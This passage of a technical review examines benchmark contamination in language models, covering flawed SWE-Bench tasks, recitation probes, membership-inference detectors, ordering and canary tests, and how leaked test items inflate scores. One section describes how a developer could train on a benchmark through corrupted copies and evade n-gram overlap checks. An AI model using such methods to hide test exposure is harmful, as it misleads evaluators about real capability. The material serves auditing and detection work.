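OpenAI's finding about flawed tasks is separate from the one about contamination. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests require a detail that the description does not mention, such as a function name. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description does not request. The 59.4% rate does not apply to all 500 tasks, since OpenAI chose the 138 because they were hard for o3.

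A flawed test usually lowers scores by rejecting correct work, whereas contamination raises them. A flawed test can also reward contamination. If it requires a function name that appears nowhere in the task, a model that remembers the original fix can pass while a better programmer fails.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after its probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination there and no model recited a complete gold patch. But in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer study. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 of these as broken, and a separate review by engineers counted 249. OpenAI did not publish the verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points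 out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

The July review's figures give a reason to check again for contamination, which the review did not measure. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks were sound, and about 30 more had tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks that were broken in some other way, for example because the tests required something the prompt did not mention. By the engineers' figures, it must have passed at least 36. The model may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the fixes. In its April announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had noted evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic's screening had also flagged some of the benchmark's tasks.

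### When a model recites nothing

A model's failure to recite an item is weak evidence that the item was new, partly because many models refuse to recite. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark, gave models each question's image and the first 35% of its text and asked them to continue. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-3-Pro refused in the great majority of cases, so the test revealed little about what they had seen. Golchin and Surdeanu suspected that safety filters against reproducing copyrighted text had blocked an earlier probe of GPT-4.

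How much a model recites also depends on the wording of the prompt. In *Alpaca against Vicuna*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024) had one model write and refine prompts for another. The resulting text overlapped with the training data 23.7% more than text obtained with the best earlier methods. A model that recites nothing in response to one simple prompt may recite a good deal in response to a better one.

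Even the best prompt can miss prior exposure, because a model can benefit from text it cannot recite. A model that trained on an Arabic translation of a test question may recognise the English version without being able to quote it. Similarly, a programmer who remembers that a bug was in the login code has a head start, even if they can't recall the exact fix. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its own completion test does not rule out that models had read broadly about the subject of the questions.

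Comparing a model's solutions with the reference solutions has the same weakness. In the coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026), successful solutions did not resemble the reference solutions closely enough to suggest copying. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but a model could still have remembered which part of the program to change and written the code itself.

### Reciting text that was not in the training data

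In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's ability to recite a text proves that it was trained on that exact text. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters from scratch and gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document. For 151,598 documents, it produced the next 25 tokens exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model could still complete about 40% of the passages.

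The main explanation was that near-copies of the passages, with a few different characters, had survived the deletion. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random sample of these passages and found a near-copy of every one. When they also deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share that the model could complete fell to about 1%. Much of what remained was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on another model, found that many memorised passages were software licences and other standard text.

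These results only slightly weaken recitation as evidence against a novelty claim. Training on a near-copy of a test item also exposes the model to it, so it hardly matters whether the model saw the exact item or a version with different punctuation. But the predictable passages show that a model can complete some text without having seen any copy, so a tester should ignore matches on stock phrases and look for arbitrary details, such as Gemini's line numbers.

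The experiment casts more doubt on searches for n-gram overlap, and Liu and colleagues also showed how a developer could deliberately evade one. They chose texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They then fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of a text, replacing some tokens with random ones or capitalizing letters at random. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to recite one of the texts word for word from copies in which about half the tokens were random. A dishonest developer could train on a benchmark this way and truthfully report no n-gram overlap, but a completion probe might still expose the training.

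### When the probe supplies the answer

A probe can also produce a match by giving the model too much help. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5 had access to the gold patch throughout and was used to get the other model to reproduce it. Each hint makes a correct reply easier to infer, as the example about the missing username shows. OpenAI used a second judge to catch this but does not report how reliable it was.

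Repeated attempts add to the problem. Suppose a model that has never seen a fix has a 2% chance per turn of guessing enough of it to earn a "strong" rating. If the turns are independent, its chance of earning one within 15 turns is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26

so the probe would wrongly flag about 130 of 500 tasks. The 2% is invented, and the real rate may be far lower, but OpenAI published nothing from which to estimate it.

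Testers can limit how much a prompt helps the model in several ways. Kassem and colleagues penalised prompts that shared too much wording with the text they were trying to recover. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* revealed each description gradually to show how much the model needed before it recalled the fix. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, gave models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. It acknowledges that distinctive options can still give the question away. For example, a list of four drugs for the same disease narrows it down considerably.

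The best check is to run the same probe, with the same number of turns, on similar tasks written after the model's training cut-off. Any "strong" ratings on those tasks are false alarms, and the more common they are, the less reliable "strong" ratings on older tasks are. OpenAI's results on SWE-Bench Pro are a partial substitute. The probe found much less evidence of contamination there, so it does not rate every task "strong". But SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are longer, which makes their fixes harder both to guess and to memorise, and some of the tasks were probably in the training data too.

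## Statistical tests for exposure and their error rates

Training on a text usually raises the probability that a model assigns to it, even if the model cannot recite it. Membership inference uses this effect to guess whether a particular text was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, treated it as a threat to privacy. Their test cases included hospital discharge records, where merely showing that a record was in the training data can reveal something about the patient.

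An exposure test's false-positive rate is how often it flags material that the model never trained on, and its power is how often it flags material that the model did train on. A positive result means little unless the false-positive rate is low, and a negative result means little unless the power is high.

### From token probabilities to a score

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. The simplest test, described in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), uses the model's loss on the text, which is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a text with a low loss is more likely to have been in the training data.

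*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a refinement called Min-K% Prob, which ignores most of the text and looks only at the tokens the model predicted worst. An unseen text usually contains a few improbable words, and training on it makes those words less improbable. If E is the set containing the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

Min-K% = average of log p(token | earlier tokens) over the tokens in E

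For example, the sentence "The baker sold 14 loaves before lunch and 28 after" has ten tokens if each word counts as one. The probabilities below are invented.

| Word | Model that has not seen it | Model that has |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| baker | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| sold | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 14 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| loaves | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| before | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| lunch | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| and | 0.30 | 0.30 |
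| 28 | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| after | 0.30 | 0.35 |

With k = 20, the score uses the two least probable words. For the first model, these are "baker" and "28", so the score is (ln 0.002 + ln 0.005) / 2 = −5.76. For the second, they are "baker" and "14", so the score is (ln 0.01 + ln 0.05) / 2 = −3.80. The average over all ten words rises much less, from −2.77 to −2.06, because most of the words were easy to predict anyway.

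In practice, the tester has only one model and doesn't know which column it belongs in. The tester has to choose a threshold, say −4.5, and flag any text that scores above it. But a sentence such as "The cat sat on the mat" would score above almost any threshold whether or not the model had seen it. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to flag unseen texts made of common words.

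Later detectors are meant to correct for predictability. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty about each next token from its loss on that token. A low loss is then stronger evidence of exposure where many different words could have come next. The detector improved on earlier ones by at most 3.5% on the usual measure of accuracy, and one of the two main test collections was WikiMIA, whose labels have a serious flaw.

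### Early successes that came from dates

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as its AUC, the probability that a random seen text scores higher than a random unseen one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Min-K% beat the best earlier method by 7.4% on WikiMIA, a collection of passages from Wikipedia pages about events. *Gap-K%* (2026) explains that WikiMIA labels a passage as seen or unseen by its date.

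The labels are probably right, but they make the test too easy. Passages about events in 2023 mention the year 2023 and differ from older passages in topic and style. A program can therefore tell newer passages from older ones without consulting the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that such programs reliably separate the supposedly seen and unseen texts in the collections used to evaluate detectors. A high AUC on these collections may show only that the detector responds to the age of a text.

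The effect largely disappears when the two groups of texts come from the same source. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models of up to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile and found that detectors barely beat guessing in most settings. They give two reasons. A model usually reads each text in a huge corpus only once or a few times, so any one text leaves little trace. Unseen articles also share many phrases with articles in the corpus, which blurs the boundary between seen and unseen.

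*SoK* (2024), by Matthieu Meeus and colleagues, reduces the bias from dates by comparing preprints from the month before a model's cut-off with preprints from the month after. Simple text classifiers could no longer tell the two groups apart. This makes the evaluation fairer, but it only works for sources that publish steadily.

Better detectors might still find more. The strongest methods train many reference models, some with a given text and some without, to learn how much that text changes a model's behaviour. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested this approach on models of up to a billion parameters. The approach worked better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider could not do the same for a commercial model, because it would require training many similar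 models.

The number of copies matters more than the choice of detector. Wei and colleagues used pairs of 8-billion-parameter models called Hubble, trained on 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair also received benchmark questions, with the number of copies of each question chosen at random, so differences in date or style between the questions cannot explain the results. On MMLU questions, Min-K% barely beat chance for questions inserted once, with an AUC of 0.55, but its AUC rose to 0.77 for 16 copies and 1.00 for 64 or 256 copies.

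Weak signals can add up over many texts. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only when the tester pools many documents. Benchmarks suit this approach because they have hundreds or thousands of items, but pooling also accumulates any error that affects every item the same way.

### How well detection works in 2026

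For most commercial models, a tester sees only the text of the answers, not the token probabilities. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) compared four detectors that need only the text, on six models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One detector asks the model to fill in a masked name. Another shows it a passage with three paraphrases and asks which is the original. All four had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. The more advanced models identified more of the old passages but also more of the new ones, presumably because they can work out the answer from context.

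The labels in this study are weak, so the result may be somewhat too pessimistic. Janicki and colleagues assumed that passages from late 2020 were in the training data. The Wikipedia passages they labeled as unseen came from 2025 versions of the same articles, and some of that text had probably been in the articles for years.

Repeated sampling also requires only text. One method, CDD, asks a model the same question 50 times and flags the question if many of the answers are nearly identical, on the theory that a model will repeat an answer it has memorised. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested CDD on small models deliberately fine-tuned on benchmark questions. For the largest model, CDD's accuracy exceeded 55% in only seven of 27 combinations of benchmark, number of copies and training method. Loss-based detection exceeded 55% in 26 and Min-K% in 25.

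CDD fails because a model can learn from a leaked question without memorising one fixed answer. The other two methods' margin is less impressive at one copy, where several of their accuracies were between 58% and 60%. Sela used the best threshold for each, and with 100 exposed and 100 clean questions, even a score unrelated to exposure would average about 54% accuracy that way.

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, has the best headline result. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure how probable each item is on its own and again after another item from the same dataset. For an unfamiliar dataset, the extra item usually helps by showing the model the format and style. If the model already knows the dataset, the extra item adds nothing and may disrupt what it has memorised. With

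Δ(x) = log-probability of x after another item − log-probability of x alone

the CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative. If the extra item lowers the probability of 85 questions out of 100, the score is 85%.

CoDeC separated datasets that models had trained on from those they had not with an AUC of 99.9%. However, the first group consisted of parts of training corpora and the second of recent benchmarks, news and websites, so differences in date and style could have contributed to the result, as in WikiMIA. The comparison also shows only that CoDeC can tell whole datasets apart. After a model was fine-tuned on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC scores were also high on MMLU questions it had not seen.

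CoDeC appears to detect familiarity with a type of text rather than exposure to particular test items. OLMo 7B's CoDeC scores on its training datasets rose sharply within the first 10,000 of 477,000 training steps and then changed little. By step 10,000, the model had done about 2% of its training, so it had probably not yet read most of the texts it was scored on. Zawalski and colleagues state that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data.

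Post-training makes detection harder because it changes how a model writes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection*, ran one detector on book passages with two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The AUC was 0.936 for the base version and 0.888 for the version trained to follow instructions. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the share of exposed passages it detected fell from 68.2% to 53.6%. The passages were the same for both versions, so the drop is informative even if differences between old and new books inflate the results for both. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* finds that developers of reasoning models can easily evade detection.

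Even with those figures, a single flagged item would not justify accusing a developer. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions leaked. A detector that flags 53.6% of leaked questions and 5% of clean ones would flag about 54 leaked questions and 45 clean ones, so nearly half of the flagged questions would be clean.

### Pooled tests on real benchmarks

The most direct check on pooled methods comes from Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. They ran CoDeC and two versions of a method called dataset inference on 25 models, most of which have at least partly known training data. Of the 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct.

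Dataset inference computes several membership scores, including loss, for every item in a suspect set and in a reference set that the model has certainly not seen. It then tests whether the suspect set looks more like training data than the reference set does. It got 28 of 32 verdicts right when the reference texts came from the same part of the Pile as the suspect texts. CoDeC got 16 right because it flagged all the texts as seen.

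The results were different for OLMo 2 on three ordinary benchmarks. The model had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. Dataset inference flagged the training questions of all three, for every model size. It probably flagged MMLU and DROP wrongly because it used each benchmark's test questions as the reference set, and these may differ from the training questions in difficulty or style. Dataset inference got 12 of 18 verdicts right and CoDeC got nine, while answering "not exposed" every time would have got 15 right.

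The second version of dataset inference replaces unseen reference texts with imitations of the suspect texts, written by a small model. When that model had only 2,000 texts to learn from, its imitations were so poor that a classifier could often tell them from the originals without using the suspect model. The method was right in 12 of 32 cases. With imitations from a generator trained on nearly all the available data, it was right in 23. Benchmarks rarely have enough text to train such a generator.

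These errors include both false positives and false negatives. In the medical tests, dataset inference missed every model's training on the MedQA-USMLE exam questions. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection cannot replace disclosure of the training data. They used default settings throughout, so careful tuning might raise the 60%, but an auditor of a closed model has no confirmed cases of exposure or non-exposure to tune against.

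### Why a false-positive rate needs an unexposed model

A more accurate detector would not solve the whole problem, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*. Suppose a tester observes that a model has a suspiciously low loss on a text x. To call this evidence of training, the tester has to know how often a model would have such a low loss without having trained on x. The false-positive rate is therefore

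FPR = probability that the test flags x, over models trained without x

Measuring this requires retraining the model without x, preferably many times. Nobody outside the company can do that, and it would be too expensive even for the company.

Researchers usually estimate a test's false-positive rate by running it on other texts that the model certainly has not seen and counting how many it flags. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example of how this can fail. Suppose a model that was not trained on a text x has a loss of 0 on x half the time and 1 otherwise, depending on chance events in training, while its loss on all other unseen texts is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag x half the time but would flag none of the other texts, so its estimated false-positive rate would be zero. This example is extreme, but benchmark items are often unusual too.

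The substitute texts may also differ from x in other ways, as the newer passages in WikiMIA do. Using texts dated just before and just after the cut-off reduces these differences. But if the developer collected that source a year before the cut-off, the texts assumed to be seen would also be unseen, and there would be no exposure for the test to detect.

Comparing x with its unpublished drafts can also mislead, because publishing x changes the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that was never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter", because it was trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites.

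That objection matters a great deal in a copyright case but less for a novelty claim, because a test question that a model learned from a forum discussion instead of the benchmark file was still not new to it. The objection still applies in part, because a published question can also prompt articles about its subject, and learning the subject from those articles is not exposure to the question.

Benchmark creators can avoid this problem by making a random choice before publication that carries no meaning and that nobody will discuss. The model's responses to the options that were not chosen then show how an unexposed model would treat the chosen one. Several tests use this idea to give error rates that a sceptical developer would have to accept.

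### The ordering test

Benchmark files list their questions in a fixed order, which in most benchmarks is arbitrary. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, while a model that has never seen the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) based a test on this difference in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

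The tester joins all the questions into one long text in their published order and asks the model for its log-probability. The tester then shuffles the questions, asks again, and repeats this many times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least as high as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 99 shuffles, p is 1/100 = 0.01 if the published order scores higher than all of them. If four shuffles score at least as high, p is 5/100 = 0.05, and if 30 do, it is 0.31. For an unexposed model, the published order is one of 100 random orders and is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it ranks first is therefore at most 1 in 100, however the model works and whatever else it was trained on.

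This guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the questions was equally likely before publication. Numbered questions violate it, and so does a file that runs from easy to hard or groups similar questions together. A model could assign such an order a higher probability without having trained on the file. Oren and colleagues found evidence of this in MMLU, which consists of 57 files. They ran their test on GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and on a model trained only on medical literature. Neither could have trained on MMLU, but the test flagged 14 of the files for at least one of them. They urge benchmark authors to shuffle their files before publication and to announce that they did so.

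The test also requires token probabilities, and it detects only copies that keep the published order. It would miss a copy in which every question had been paraphrased, or one in which the developer had shuffled the questions before training.

With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01. A faster version divides the file into, say, 50 blocks of 20 questions. For each block, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. A standard t-test then checks whether the 50 differences are positive on average. The guarantee becomes approximate, but p can be very small.

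Oren and colleagues measured the test's power by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, with ten test sets mixed in. The faster version missed all three test sets that appeared once, with p between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, and for MNLI, a test of logical inference, p was 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The basic version would need about 100 billion shuffles to produce a p-value that low. In another experiment, the test began to detect some sets at two copies and became fairly reliable at around four.

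Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, on seven benchmarks other than MMLU. Only one result was notably low, p = 0.001 for Mistral on the science exam set ARC. If none of the models had seen the benchmarks, the chance of at least one result that low in 28 tests would be about 3%. This suggests exposure, but Oren and colleagues rightly don't call it proof.

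### Secret strings and watermarks

A benchmark author can build the same kind of evidence into a file. The author lists, say, 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, hides it in the published file and keeps the other 999 secret. After a model comes out, the author ranks all 1,000 by the probability it assigns to them. If the author decided in advance to accuse the developer only when the published string is among the top k of N strings, then

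FPR ≤ k / N

With k = 5 and N = 1,000, the false-positive rate is at most 0.5%. If the model was never exposed to the published string, the draw had no influence on the model, so at most five of the 1,000 possible draws would have put the string in the top five. The test doesn't require retraining a model or understanding why it ranks some strings above others.

The string must be drawn at random and be meaningless enough that nobody writes about it. The result then proves that the string was in the training data but, as with ordinary canary strings, it doesn't prove that the questions were. Putting a different random string in every question would help, but people who quote a question usually leave such strings out.

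Watermarks are harder to separate from the questions because they are part of the wording. The benchmark's author uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then has a language model reword each question with a slight preference for green ones. A model trained on the questions may pick up this preference. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage that would contain about nine green tokens by chance but contains 28, which has a probability of less than one in a trillion.

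They report that tests can detect training on watermarked text with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. A benchmark of a few hundred questions would make up far less than 5% of a pretraining dataset, though it could make up much more of a small fine-tuning dataset. A watermark test therefore has a low false-positive rate but may miss a leak in pretraining. The third kind of evidence that Zhang and colleagues accept is a long, accurate recitation of unpredictable text.

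### Inserting test items on purpose

Developers, unlike outsiders, can create an unexposed comparison group during training. Wei and colleagues propose that developers randomly choose some of a benchmark's test items, add them to the training data in known numbers of copies, and keep others out. After training, the developer can see how a detector scores each group. The two groups have the same style, difficulty and date on average because they were split at random.

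The developer then fits a curve that converts a detector's score s into a probability of exposure:

P(exposed) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × s))

The inserted and excluded items determine a and b. About ten items were enough to do so, and a curve fitted to one dataset often worked for others. Even inserted Wikipedia passages often sufficed, so a developer might not have to give up any benchmark questions. Developers may be willing to insert such items, since the developers of the open model Apertus have already inserted canaries to study memorisation.

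Calibration makes a detector's probabilities match the observed rates of exposure, but it does not help the detector distinguish exposed questions from new ones. For questions that leaked once, where the AUC is about 0.55, the calibrated probability of exposure will stay close to the average for the whole benchmark.

The probabilities can also correct a score without discarding suspicious items. For each item, Wei and colleagues' combined estimate is

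P(exposed) × P(correct without exposure) + (1 − P(exposed)) × result

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly, the question was exposed with probability 0.8, and an unexposed model would get it right with probability 0.4. The question then counts as 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 instead of 1. This avoids the bias that comes from dropping leaked items when mostly hard ones leaked. It did best under many conditions in their simulations, but predicting how an unexposed model would have answered takes far more data than ten items.

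### What a non-significant result permits one to say

A test result above the usual limit of p = 0.05 does not show that a benchmark is clean. How far it should reassure anyone depends on the power. Suppose there was a 30% chance that a benchmark leaked, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate finds nothing. If the test had 80% power, the chance of a leak falls to

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 8%

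With a power of 10%, it falls only to 29%, so the test was hardly worth running.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate what a test could have found. Let m be the number of items tested. Let e be the detector's efficacy, which is the difference between its average scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. If only a fraction of the items leaked, the average score shifts by that fraction of e, while the random error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the smallest detectable fraction is roughly

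2.486 / (e × √m)

The constant is the sum of 1.645, which sets the false-positive rate, and 0.841, which sets the power.

| Items tested | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 (the size of GPQA Diamond) | 88% | 35% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 16% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 5% | 2% |

Shihab and colleagues trained a small model, Pythia-160M, on four copies of each of 200 reading questions and measured the effect. In the same units as e, the effect was about 1.0 for exact copies, 0.7 for paraphrases and 0.4 for copies with the words shuffled. Training on the answers alone produced no detectable effect. These figures come from a short run of extra training, so the effect is probably smaller for text that appears early in a long pretraining run.

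The Hubble results allow a rough estimate for text that appears only once in pretraining. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.55 corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.18. On a benchmark the size of GPQA Diamond, about 98% of the questions would then have to leak for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the leak.

The formula tends to underestimate how many items a test needs when samples are small. In nine trials that passed the checks for comparable texts, its item counts always gave less than 80% power, and the tests needed about 1.2 to 1.9 times as many items. Shihab and colleagues got better results by simulating the actual test on known seen and unseen items. Proving that at least a certain fraction of items leaked requires even more items. At the efficacies they measured, certifying leaks of 10% to 20% would take between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group.

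All of this requires items that the model is known to have seen and items it is known not to have seen, and an outsider usually lacks these for a closed model. The outsider can still publish a table like the one above and let readers judge which efficacy is plausible, and should at least report the uncertainty. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) found that models located the right file somewhat more often on benchmark tasks than on comparison tasks, but the differences in its main analysis were within the margins of error. It calls the result inconclusive rather than clean.

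Oren and colleagues also use their own power measurements to interpret the non-significant results for public models. They consider it unlikely that those models saw most of the test sets more than two to ten times. This is the right way to state such a result, but the numbers are uncertain because they come from a small model trained on 20 billion tokens. A copy may be easier or harder to detect in a larger model trained on far more text. The estimate also covers only copies of the file in its published order, so the models could still have seen each question once, or many times with different wording.

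## How much exposure raises a score

A detector can at best show that a model trained on a test item. To measure how much this changed the score, we would need to know what the same model would have scored without the item, and nobody knows that for a released model. Comparing leaked items with clean ones isn't a reliable way to estimate that score, so the direct way to measure the effect is to train a model twice, with and without the test items, and keep everything else the same.

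A design that takes less compute is to train one model on a random selection of the items, then compare its scores on those items with its scores on the rest. Developers can also use this design to calibrate a detector. The comparison works only if learning one item doesn't help with another. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024) found near-duplicate questions in all the benchmarks they used and removed them. They then checked that a heavily exposed model scored about the same on the left-out questions as a clean model (42.2% against 41.9%).

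*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used 2,048 invented programming tasks. Each task offers four values, and a private fact that nobody could work out determines which is correct. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half the tasks and a second copy on the facts for the other half, so every task had both an exposed and an unexposed result. Accuracy was 25% without exposure, the same as guessing. With 64 training examples per fact, it was between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the programming language. The size of the increase partly reflects the set-up, because Singh scaled down the effect of the extra training by a different factor in each case.

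### Copies, model size and other training text

Bordt and colleagues trained models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Some questions appeared four times, others appeared up to 144 times, and 10,000 were left out. The runs below used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that a study of the Chinchilla model found made the best use of a fixed computing budget.

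| Parameters | Questions left out | 4 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 95.4% |

Four copies in the training data raised the smallest model's score by about 6 points and the two largest models' scores by 16. When all the models trained on the same 7 billion tokens, the gains ranged more widely, from 5 points to 20. Training on more of other text reduced the gain. In a 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies added 18 points when the model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but produced no measurable gain at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

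Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern at a larger scale in *Hubble*. They inserted the same texts into training runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, the models memorised less in the longer run on nearly every task. In the shorter run, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. For the 8-billion-parameter model, though, 100 billion tokens is less than the compute-optimal amount under the Chinchilla scaling laws, and developers now usually train models of that size for much longer.

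### Copies of MATH in web text

In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to prefer one short option to a few others. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, a test where the model has to write out a solution. It has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of size (34 million to 344 million parameters) and number of copies of the test set in the training data (0 to 3,162). The copies replaced web text, so the total amount of training data stayed the same.

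Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the benchmark scored about as badly as models trained on none. With around 100 copies, they scored near the maximum. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest's, far more than any accidental leak would. The gain came entirely from memorisation. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none of them. But models this small can't do competition mathematics anyway, so they had little ability to apply to a changed problem.

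The most striking result concerns the models' loss on the reference solutions. For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

L = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

where C is the amount of computation used in training. The second term shrinks towards zero as C grows, so E(R) is the estimated floor that no amount of computation would get below. The floor for clean training was 3.594. Almost all the models trained with even one copy had a lower loss than that, and with 316 copies the floor itself fell to 0.035. If the curves hold, one copy of the test set is worth more than unlimited computation on clean text.

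That assumption is doubtful, because the curve for clean training is based on only five small models. A loss of 3.594 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of under 3%. Large models predict mathematical text far better than that, so the true floor is probably much lower. The result is still good evidence that a model learns something from a single copy, but a single copy didn't raise these models' scores.

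Schaeffer and colleagues then trained some models for up to 16 times as long on fresh web text. This improved the clean models' predictions of MATH solutions but worsened those of the heavily exposed models by diluting their advantage. The extra training stopped helping the smallest models once they had been trained on 32 copies, and models with 93 million parameters once they had been trained on one.

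Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the loss on the test problems for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of them and raised it for models that had seen more. The heavily exposed models were still learning some mathematics, since their predictions usually improved on problems with changed numbers, but they were losing memorised solutions faster. A score that drops after fine-tuning may therefore be a sign of earlier exposure.

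### Temperature and answer length

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly exposed models but cut those of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40. Memorised solutions are easily disrupted because one unusual token can lead the model away from the memorised text. If a model has a 99% chance of picking the memorised token at each step, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

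In practice the chance is not constant, because a model becomes surer of a memorised text the further it gets. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token t as

E + A × t^(−α)

If E is above zero, some risk remains at every token, and the chance of finishing falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the risk falls so quickly from one token to the next that the chance of finishing levels off at about e^(−A/(α−1)), however long the solution. If E is close to zero and α is 1 or less, the chance still falls towards zero, but more slowly. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens when the temperature was raised to 1, and almost all of its accuracy on solutions of 400 tokens.

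Long solutions therefore give some protection against recall, but only if the model has to reproduce them. Many mathematics tests grade only the final answer. If a model remembers that an AIME question's answer is 70, it needs to recall only a token or two, and it can write any reasoning before the answer.

### Forgetting

To see how long the effect lasts, Bordt and colleagues inserted questions during one early stretch of a 124-million-parameter model's training, then continued with fresh text. After one more Chinchilla amount of text, the model still did better on every group of inserted questions. After five, it did no better even on questions it had seen 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the experiment and also found substantial forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after the same amount of further training, so it seems safer to say that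 the effect becomes small than that it disappears.

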